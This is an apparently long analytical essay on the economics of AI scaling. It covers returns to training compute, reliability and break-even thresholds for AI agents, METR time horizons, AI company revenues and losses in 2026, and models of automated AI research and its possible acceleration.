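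Both experiments leave out a much larger possible gain. They measure how quickly a person works, and the person's time remains the main cost however good the model becomes. The answers of all 13 models to nearly 1,400 translation tasks cost less than a dollar in total, under a tenth of a cent per text, while each text earned its translator at least $1.67. If clients accepted a model's translation without a translator, the cost would fall by a factor of more than a thousand in one step. An elasticity measured just before that step would give no sign of it. (How reliable a model has to be before anyone hands over a task is a separate question.)

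Some benchmarks do test whole tasks. *GDPval*, from OpenAI, covers professional work in 44 occupations and finds that the best models are approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. Their performance improved roughly linearly over time, as Altman's logarithm would predict with compute growing exponentially. However, the benchmark measures only quality and doesn't show how value depends on it.

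### Falling prices

A new model has to compete with last year's capability, which now sells for less. Suppose the older model does $100 worth of work for $10, and the new one does $116 worth. A customer will pay up to $26 for the new model. Once rivals sell the older capability for $1, which takes a year at the rate Altman gives, the customer will pay at most $17. The improvement is still worth $16, but the developer can charge $9 less for the new model.

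*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue. Higher use more than made up for this, and revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Altman was therefore right, at least in that quarter, that more use outweighs lower prices.

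Prices and quality can also fall in the markets where people sell what they make with AI. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes a study of book publishing by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel. New releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality declined. Reimers and Waldfogel still estimate that readers could eventually gain 25% to 50% in consumer surplus, the difference between what books are worth to them and what they pay. Most of that gain would never become revenue for an AI company.

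GPT-4.5 shows why it is hard to judge a model's value from its loss. It had a low loss but scored below o3, so a buyer with difficult problems to solve would have done better with o3. Its size also raised the cost of every answer, because a standard model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the computation for each token. The extra cost hardly matters to translators whose token bills come to less than a dollar, but it matters a great deal to a company running a model over millions of documents, where a slightly better answer may not be worth ten times the price. When a lower loss comes from a larger model, the benefits have to justify the extra cost of each use as well as the cost of training.

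### The weakest step

Merali (2025) extrapolates from the experimental results to the whole economy and estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade. The estimate follows a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and by the average productivity gain on those tasks (a projected 175%). In Acemoglu's method, however, the last number is the saving in labour costs, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker whose productivity rises by 175% needs 64% less time for the same work. Using 64% instead of 175% gives a total gain of about 7%.

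The method also counts each task's gain independently of the others, but many jobs consist of steps that depend on one another. Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. This may be one reason why savings on single tasks are hard to find in broader data. In a Danish study of 25,000 workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Imas also describes, 19% of workers at firms that provided chatbots and training saved over an hour a day. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) attributes this more to benchmarks, which are a poor match for the tasks people do at work.

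If an analyst spends five hours interviewing people for a report and five hours writing it, a model that doubles the writing speed saves 2.5 hours. Doubling it again saves 1.25 hours, and a third doubling saves about 40 minutes. Faster writing can't bring the total below the five hours of interviews. But once the writing takes no time, halving the interview time doubles the number of reports the analyst can produce, whereas at the beginning it would have raised the number by only a third.

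Economists call steps like these weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes how Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the idea to computers. A desktop machine has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

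Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for the extreme case in which machines do some tasks without any limit on quantity and all other work stays as it was. If those tasks accounted for a share s of the economy's costs, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Every task is essential when σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

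| Share of costs automated without limit | Gain in output, σ = 0.3 | Gain in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 0.9% | 2% |
| One third (half of all labour) | 19% | 50% |
| 90% | 168% | 900% |
| 99% | 620% | 9,900% |

(Jones and Tonetti round the 19% down to 18%.)

The figures near the top are low in large part because they assume that the remaining work stays as it was. An analyst who no longer has to write but takes on no more interviews produces no more reports. If all the workers and machines that automation frees could move to the remaining tasks and be equally useful there, the same production function would give a gain of about 78% in the second row, instead of 19%. Retraining and relocation take time, so the actual gain is probably between the two and rises towards the higher figure over the years.

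The lower rows show a mechanism that Altman's essay lacks. At σ = 0.3, automating the first half of the economy multiplies output by about 1.3, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by 2.7. If each step of intelligence automates a similar number of further tasks, value could well grow faster than exponentially once few tasks are left. The model predicts modest gains while many tasks remain, so the elasticity could be low today and very high later.

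Estimates differ on how soon that might happen. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, Jones and Tonetti's simulation puts incomes in 2060 only 13% above their previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only when the last weak links disappear. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links are an advantage for someone who wants to do damage, because breaking a single link may be enough.

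### Revenue against spending

The companies' results show how much customers pay now. OpenAI's revenue reached about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it came from customers who pay by the token.

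These growth rates are not a reliable guide to the elasticity of revenue with respect to training compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year across the industry. If that alone had driven revenue, the elasticity would be about 1.6 for Anthropic and 0.7 for OpenAI, which would mean increasing returns for Anthropic and diminishing returns for OpenAI from much the same technology. Ord's objection to reading OpenAI's earlier revenue as a return on compute applies here too. New customers, new products and competition between the two companies probably explain most of the difference.

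OpenAI's operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in a quarter when revenue grew by about 50%, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). These figures imply that costs rose by about $1.25 for each additional dollar of revenue. They exclude stock pay, which added another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock pay and charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, it made a profit in both quarters, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%. On that basis, each additional dollar of revenue came with roughly 94 cents of additional cost. The company blames the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. It bought about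 $5 billion of this short-notice capacity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Neither ratio measures the return on a training run, because a quarter's costs include research and training for models that have not yet earned anything, and its revenue comes partly from models paid for earlier. During rapid growth, this mismatch makes a good investment look worse than it is, though it can also hide a bad one for as long as investors keep funding the company. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the commitment makes sense only if customers value the next models far more than the present ones, or if many more customers arrive.

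## Thresholds: when a small improvement changes what can be done

Anthropic's commitments would be easier to justify if customers could give the next models work that people still do. A small improvement can be enough if the current model falls just short of what the job requires.

A company might have clerks who match each supplier invoice to an order, phone the supplier if the amounts disagree, and approve the payment. If the company can accept one wrong payment in 200, it can use a model that gets one in 300 wrong but not one that gets one in 100 wrong. The reliability threshold is the success rate at which people can use a model's work. The break-even threshold is the point at which the model costs less than a person, counting the time people spend checking its work and redoing what it gets wrong. The completeness threshold is the point at which the model can do the last step that still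 needs a person. Until the model can phone suppliers, the company has to keep clerks, however well the model does everything else.

AI agents can be much better at some steps of a project than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research agents, which succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would finish about 20% of such projects. Succeeding at every check would raise that only to 25%, while doubling its success rate on the coding tasks would raise it to about 40%.

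Some apparent jumps in ability come only from how a benchmark scores answers. These three thresholds affect what a customer pays, so changing the scoring rule would not remove them.

### Success on a single task

Suppose that a model's success rate on a task, p, rises with training compute C along an S-shaped curve:

p = C^s / (C^s + C_0^s)

C_0 is the compute at which the model succeeds half the time, and s sets how steep the curve is. The odds of success, p/(1−p), are then (C/C_0)^s, a power law. To find the elasticity of p, take logarithms and differentiate:

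ln p = s·ln C − ln(C^s + C_0^s)

elasticity = s − s·C^s/(C^s + C_0^s) = s(1−p)

The average return, p/C, rises while this elasticity is above 1, that is, until p reaches 1 − 1/s. The marginal return is s·p(1−p)/C. Its elasticity is s(1−2p) − 1, so it peaks at p = (1 − 1/s)/2, half the success rate at which the average return peaks. If s is 1 or less, both returns fall from the start.

With s = 2, this is the same curve as the earlier example of value with a ceiling. The table sets C_0 at 10 units of compute.

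| Compute (units) | Success rate | Average return (points per unit) | Marginal return (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6% | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 5.8 | 25% | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 80% | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 90% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0 | 0.02 |

Between 25% and 50% success, each added unit of compute contributes less than the one before but more than the average so far, so marginal returns are falling while average returns are still rising. Success rises from 6% to 80% with eight times the compute, which affects how far apart developers can space safety tests.

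The success rate is a good measure of value only if each success is worth the same and failures cost nothing. The invoice company needs a success rate of 99.5%, so the model has no value to it at any row of the table. Reaching that rate takes about 141 units. The last 41 add only half a percentage point, but they make the model usable.

### Tasks with many steps

Long tasks make the required success rate on each step much higher. If an agent completes each step with probability r, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, it completes n steps with probability r^n. The length that it completes half the time is

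n = ln(0.5)/ln(r) ≈ 0.69/ε

where ε = 1 − r is the error rate per step. At 99% reliability per step the length is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. The improvement is less than one percentage point, so a benchmark of single steps would hardly register it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) builds on this calculation to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. The experiment tested only the ability to carry out a plan. Each model received a table of words and numbers, and in every turn it had to look up the numbers for the words it was given and add them to a running total. The model already had the plan and all the facts, so failures had to come from execution. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, handled single turns almost perfectly, but within 15 turns its total was wrong more than half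 the time. A 50% success rate over 15 turns corresponds to about 95.5% reliability per turn, well below the model's performance on the first turn.

The error rate rose as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. In a test of how many steps a model could do in a single turn, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 1,000, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

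Agents can also do better than the formula if they find and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step. If a test catches nine out of ten mistakes and the agent tries again, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The same model can then complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

None of this shows that longer tasks bring increasing returns to compute. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% is a tenfold reduction, and the scaling law for errors determines what it costs. Suppose ε falls as C^(−h). Since the length is about 0.69/ε, it rises as C^h, with the same exponent. If h were 0.18, like the compute exponent for the reducible loss, ten times the length would take about 360,000 times the compute. (The two exponents need not be equal, because the loss averages over all tokens and a task may depend on only a few of them.)

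Returns could still increase if value rose steeply with length. If a task of length n is worth n^j, value grows as C^(hj), so returns increase when hj exceeds 1. With h at 0.18, a task twice as long would have to be worth more than 47 times as much. That is hard to believe as a general rule, although a month-long project that nobody can split up might well be worth far more than twice as much as a two-week one.

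A developer might instead care about one task of fixed length that is nearly within reach. For a 700-step task, reducing the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate from about 0.09% to 50%, or more than 500-fold. That gain far exceeds the tenfold increase in compute required if h is 1, but it is small next to the 360,000-fold increase required if h is 0.18.

More generally, if each step of a task fails with probability ε, the probability p of completing all n steps is about e^(−nε). If ε falls with compute as a power law with exponent h, the elasticity of p with respect to compute is h·ln(1/p). A 1% increase in compute therefore raises p by more than 1% only while p is below e^(−1/h).

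| h | Compute needed for ten times the length | Success rate up to which average returns rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 360,000-fold | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 14% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 37% |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 61% |

Compounding errors therefore produce increasing returns over a useful range only if the error rate per step already responds strongly to compute.

### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which tested 13 models on 170 tasks. The tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ranged from picking a file from a list, which takes a few seconds, to research engineering problems that take a day or more. METR paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and recorded the times of those who succeeded. It then ran each agent on the same tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to its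 success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. In the first results, this horizon doubled about every seven months, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 50 minutes.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people or agents could solve them separately.

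In early 2026, models became too capable for the tasks to measure well. In January METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the resulting confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

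METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The update also tested work that depends on judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An agent with a horizon of a week might therefore be able to build an evaluation that someone else had designed, but not take over the whole job.

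Growth in the time horizon is easier to measure than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that, for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

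### Are failures really constant?

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's data in the 2025 essay *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, its success rate halves every time the task lengthens by one 50% horizon. This is the many-step model with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a sixty-ninth. An agent that finishes week-long tasks half the time would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

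Kwa and colleagues measured a steeper decline, with 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than three. If METR's S-shaped curve held up to 99%, the 35 minutes would shrink to about 12. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

Repeated runs give stronger evidence against a constant chance of failure on every task. METR runs each agent six times per task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64. Ord's curve may still describe the average, since a longer task is more likely to contain something that the agent can't do at all. But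 with a 50% chance on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success on 88% of tasks, whereas GPT-5 wouldn't get past about two thirds however often it tried, unless it gained the abilities it lacks.

OpenAI's internal figures also show success falling more slowly with length than Ord's model predicts. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without help:

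| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would have become 21%. Researchers may delegate long tasks only when they look suitable for an agent, which would make the success rate fall less with length. OpenAI also warns that the mix of tasks changed between March and October.

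The same four numbers help with a dispute about whether the time horizon overstates progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and the ECI. For matching models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes and grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

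Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and 80% is well outside their range, but the result agrees with Naam's. Agents may have become much more useful to people who can tolerate failure half the time, but hardly more useful to people who need more reliability than that.

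METR's data also allow a rough estimate of s in the single-task model. When the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the odds of success fall as about the 0.86th power of task length. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year. Effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year on the usual trends, so the horizon grows as about the 0.85th power of effective compute. Multiplying the two exponents gives an s of about 0.73, which means the success rate on a given task has diminishing returns from the start. Using raw training compute, which grows fivefold a year, gives an s of about 1.2, and average returns would rise only until the success rate reached 19%. Both estimates are crude because part of the progress came from longer outputs.

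### A break-even calculation

Diminishing returns in the success rate are compatible with increasing returns for a customer close to break-even. Suppose a person earning w an hour would need H hours for a task. An agent attempts it first, at a token cost of k, and the person spends c hours checking the result. If the agent has failed, the person does the task from scratch. The expected cost is

k + w·c + (1−p)·w·H

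This is less than w·H, the cost without the agent, when

p > k/(w·H) + c/H

Take the $120 an hour that Ord used for an engineer and a three-hour task, which costs $360 without an agent. Tokens at 3% of the human cost, Redwood Research's estimate for successful runs, come to about $11, and half an hour of checking costs $60. The agent breaks even at a success rate of 20%. For a six-hour task with twice the tokens and checking time, the threshold is the same. OpenAI's success rates would then give these results:

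| Task | Saving per task, March | Saving per task, October |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $12 | $95 |
| 6 hours | −$48 | $110 |

On the three-hour task, the success rate doubled and the saving rose eightfold. On the six-hour task, an agent that was not worth using became worth $110 an attempt. Each additional percentage point of success on the three-hour task is worth $3.60, but only after the agent breaks even, because the customer would not use it before then.

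With s = 0.73, this implies that the elasticity of the saving with respect to effective compute is about 4 at the March success rate and about 0.7 at the October rate. Just past the threshold, the customer's saving grows much faster than compute because it starts from almost nothing. After seven months of progress, it grows more slowly than compute, so there are diminishing returns again.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the three-hour task shows at October's 46% success rate:

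| Change to the example | Success rate needed | Saving per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $95 |
| Tokens cost $100 | 44% | $6 |
| Checking takes 90 minutes | 53% | −$25 |
| The person could do the task in 36 minutes | 99% | −$38 |
| A program checks the result at no cost | 3% | $155 |

The higher token cost may be closer to actual practice. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At $11 per attempt at a three-hour task, that would pay for about 220 attempts a day, far more than one person could check. OpenAI's cost is presumably below its list prices, but agents in real research clearly use many more tokens than the successful runs in a benchmark.

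Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. A task that METR times at three hours might therefore take a maintainer only 10 to 36 minutes. Comparing an agent with the contractor's time would then make the agent look profitable in cases where the maintainer would do better without it.

The calculation also assumes that the person notices every failure. If the check misses one failure in ten and each missed failure causes $2,000 of damage, October's $95 saving falls to $6. More careful checking would catch more failures but take longer, and the table shows how quickly that uses up the saving.

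The last row of the table explains much of the difference between coding and judgment. An agent that fails 19 times out of 20 can still save money if a program can test its results. But if checking a result means redoing most of the work, c is close to H, and even an agent that never fails saves almost nothing until people trust it enough to stop checking.

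## Running many copies and automating research

The break-even calculation covers one customer and one task, but a developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. It can also use some of those copies for its own research. Running many copies and automating research can both bring increasing returns, even where the loss curve shows steeply diminishing ones.

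### Train once, run many

A developer can copy a trained model without training it again, whereas a hospital must train each surgeon separately. Epoch AI represents this difference with a production function in which output f(T, I), such as lines of code of a given quality, depends on the compute used to train a model, T, and the compute used to run it, I.

Epoch AI assumes that twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies of the same model and so produces twice as much:

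f(T, I) = g(T)·I

Here g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute. Epoch AI also assumes that a developer can save training compute by spending more on inference. For some positive constant c and any factor x,

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c)

With c at 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute matches the original if it gets ten times the inference compute. Developers help a less trained model keep up by having it reason at greater length or by picking the best of many answers, both of which use more compute when the model runs. They also make the opposite trade by training a small model on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends, or on a larger model's outputs, which takes more compute up front but less for each answer.

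Setting x equal to T and then applying the assumption about copies gives

f(T, I) = f(1, I·T^c) = g(1)·I·T^c

Output is therefore proportional to I·T^c, and doubling both inputs multiplies it by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier work on the trade-off between training and inference compute suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling either input doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it.

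The two inputs together have increasing returns if c is positive, but training compute alone has increasing returns only if c is above 1. The earnings of Merali's translators rose with training compute at an elasticity of only 0.065. Even with c that low, a developer that doubled both its training compute and the number of translators it served would multiply their total gain by about 2.09.

### Where the assumptions give way

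The trade between training and inference works over a few orders of magnitude at most. No number of copies of GPT-2 could do the work of GPT-6 Astra. But Epoch AI points out that a developer who increases both inputs together never needs a long trade. One doubling takes two short steps:

f(2T, 2I) = f(T, 2I·2^c) = 2^(1+c)·f(T, I)

The first equality involves trading training for inference by a factor of only two, and the second follows from the assumption about copies. The developer can repeat the argument from the new starting point, as long as small trades still work there.

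The compute needed per unit of output cannot keep falling as T^(−c) forever as training compute T grows, because every product needs some minimum. Epoch AI gives the example that a model needs at least about one FLOP to produce an original token. A standard model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so with c at 1 it would reach that minimum after about 37 doublings of training compute. The practical limit for most tasks, such as transcribing meetings, surely comes much earlier.

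Doubling the number of copies also doubles output only if there is twice as much separate work for them to do. On one shared project, output may grow only as I^b, with b below 1. If the tradeoff between training and inference stays the same, doubling both then multiplies output by 2^(b(1+c)). When c is 1, returns are increasing only if b is above 0.5.

Epoch AI leaves out falling prices, but they matter to anyone who pays for the chips. Suppose buyers purchase e% more output for each 1% fall in its price. Revenue is then proportional to output raised to the power 1 − 1/e, so doubling compute more than doubles revenue only if e is greater than (1+c)/c.

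| c | Output when both inputs double | e needed for revenue to more than double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 times | above 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | above 3 |
| 1 | 4 times | above 2 |

When c is 1 and e is 1.5, output quadruples but revenue rises only 1.6-fold, so the developer gets increasing returns measured in lines of code but diminishing returns measured in dollars.

### How many firms can compete

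If N companies share a fixed stock of chips equally and each trains its own model, their combined output is N^(−c) times what one company could produce with all the chips. Five companies would together produce a fifth as much as one company if c is 1, and 85% as much if c is 0.1. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need ten times as much compute per unit of output as the leader if c is 1, and 1.26 times as much if c is 0.1. A large c favours a market with one or a few developers, because the largest can undercut the others.

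This assumes that every company has to train its own model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run copies without paying for training, and companies that sell access to those copies have roughly constant returns to scale. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an estimate from May 2026 that such open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Todd thinks competition from open models makes AI more likely to sell for less than its value than for more. The largest developers would then earn most of their profit from what open models cannot yet do. Scale gives no advantage on tasks where more training no longer helps. A few companies could end up developing the best models while many others sell older ones.

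### Increasing returns without acceleration

Increasing returns are about how output would respond to more inputs at a given moment, while acceleration means that the growth rate rises over time. If a developer with c at 1 doubles its chips every year, its output quadruples every year. The developer has increasing returns but no acceleration, because the growth rate stays the same.

Growth can also accelerate without increasing returns to scale. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, made up a rising share of the total, and its share would have risen this way whatever the returns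 to scale in either company.

Increasing returns cause acceleration when the output goes back into the inputs. Epoch AI illustrates this with an imaginary economy in which AI models make computer chips. A share q of the chip stock K goes to training and the rest to inference:

dK/dt = (1−q)·K·T^c

dT/dt = q·K

Doubling the number of chips doubles the training compute, which multiplies the growth rate of K by 2^c. The example assumes that chips never wear out and that all output becomes new chips. If the number of chips stayed fixed instead, T would rise by the same amount each year and the percentage growth rate of output would keep falling.

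Chan and colleagues expect any sudden acceleration to begin with software, because better software can be used in research almost at once, while chip factories take years to build.

### When the output is AI research

AI companies could automate research by running many copies of a model. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Pachocki, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to one working day. Dividing the daily output by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate applies only once models do research as well as experts and cost about as much to run as they do today.

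More efficient methods let the same chips run more of these researchers, who then look for still more efficient methods. Let A be the efficiency of the methods and E the amount of research labour. Economists commonly write

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

λ measures how much the pace of progress gains from additional researchers at a given moment, and β how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β. The usual way to state this condition is that r, defined as λ/β, must be above 1.

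On a steady growth path, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If r is 1.5, doubling the input makes methods 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.8 times as much research, which is more than enough for the next doubling. If r is 0.7, efficiency rises only 1.6-fold, which is not enough for the next doubling, and progress slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

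The condition depends on both λ and β, so the returns to hiring more researchers today do not settle it. Two invented cases show this:

| λ | β | r | Pace of progress with twice the researchers today | Progress after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 times as fast | slows down |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 times as fast | speeds up |

In the top row, research has increasing returns at every moment, but progress slows because ideas become harder to find so quickly. In the bottom row, progress accelerates even though extra researchers get in each other's way.

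Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress might accelerate, using averages from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The formula predicts infinite efficiency about two months later, so it must fail at some point, as they acknowledge. The ninth doubling takes just over two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers might avoid waiting for a new training run by improving an existing model after pretraining, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

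The value of λ is also surprisingly high. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

### Estimates of the ratio

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones from Ege Erdil and colleagues, from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

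| Estimate | Based on | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range excludes 1. Erdil's central estimate implies that automated research would slow down over time, and Davidson's implies that it would speed up, but neither data set can rule out the other result.

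Tadepalli's figure for r is the logarithm of the yearly growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. The disagreement over how fast methods improve therefore directly affects r. With the same growth in staff, Patel and Han's 1.9-fold a year would give an r of 0.75, Epoch AI's threefold would give 1.28, and the 16-fold estimate from catch-up models would give 3.2. These three estimates measure the efficiency of training, while the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of running models. Even the bias from methods that help only large runs, which Davidson considers small, could matter when r is this close to 1. With the same growth in staff, the correction in Davidson's invented example, from a 3.3-fold gain to a 2.5-fold one, would lower r from 1.40 to 1.07.

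Tadepalli adds a separate condition that AI must take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks that still need people will limit progress. Even a very large number of weak researchers cannot replace one excellent one. From METR's time horizons and the lengths of its tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. On the same scale as r, this condition has a value of 3.45, well above 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the inputs, and the efficiency condition is the harder one to meet in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

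The 3.45 figure depends on the doubtful assumption that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. When recent models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. If people still have to choose what to measure or which ideas to pursue, however long models' time horizons become, they will limit the pace of research even if r is well above 1.

### Whether a fixed stock of chips stops it

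Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as depending on both labour and compute for experiments, where σ measures how easily one replaces the other. The next table shows what σ means for a company that starts with equal amounts of both, weighted equally, and adds only researchers.

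| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

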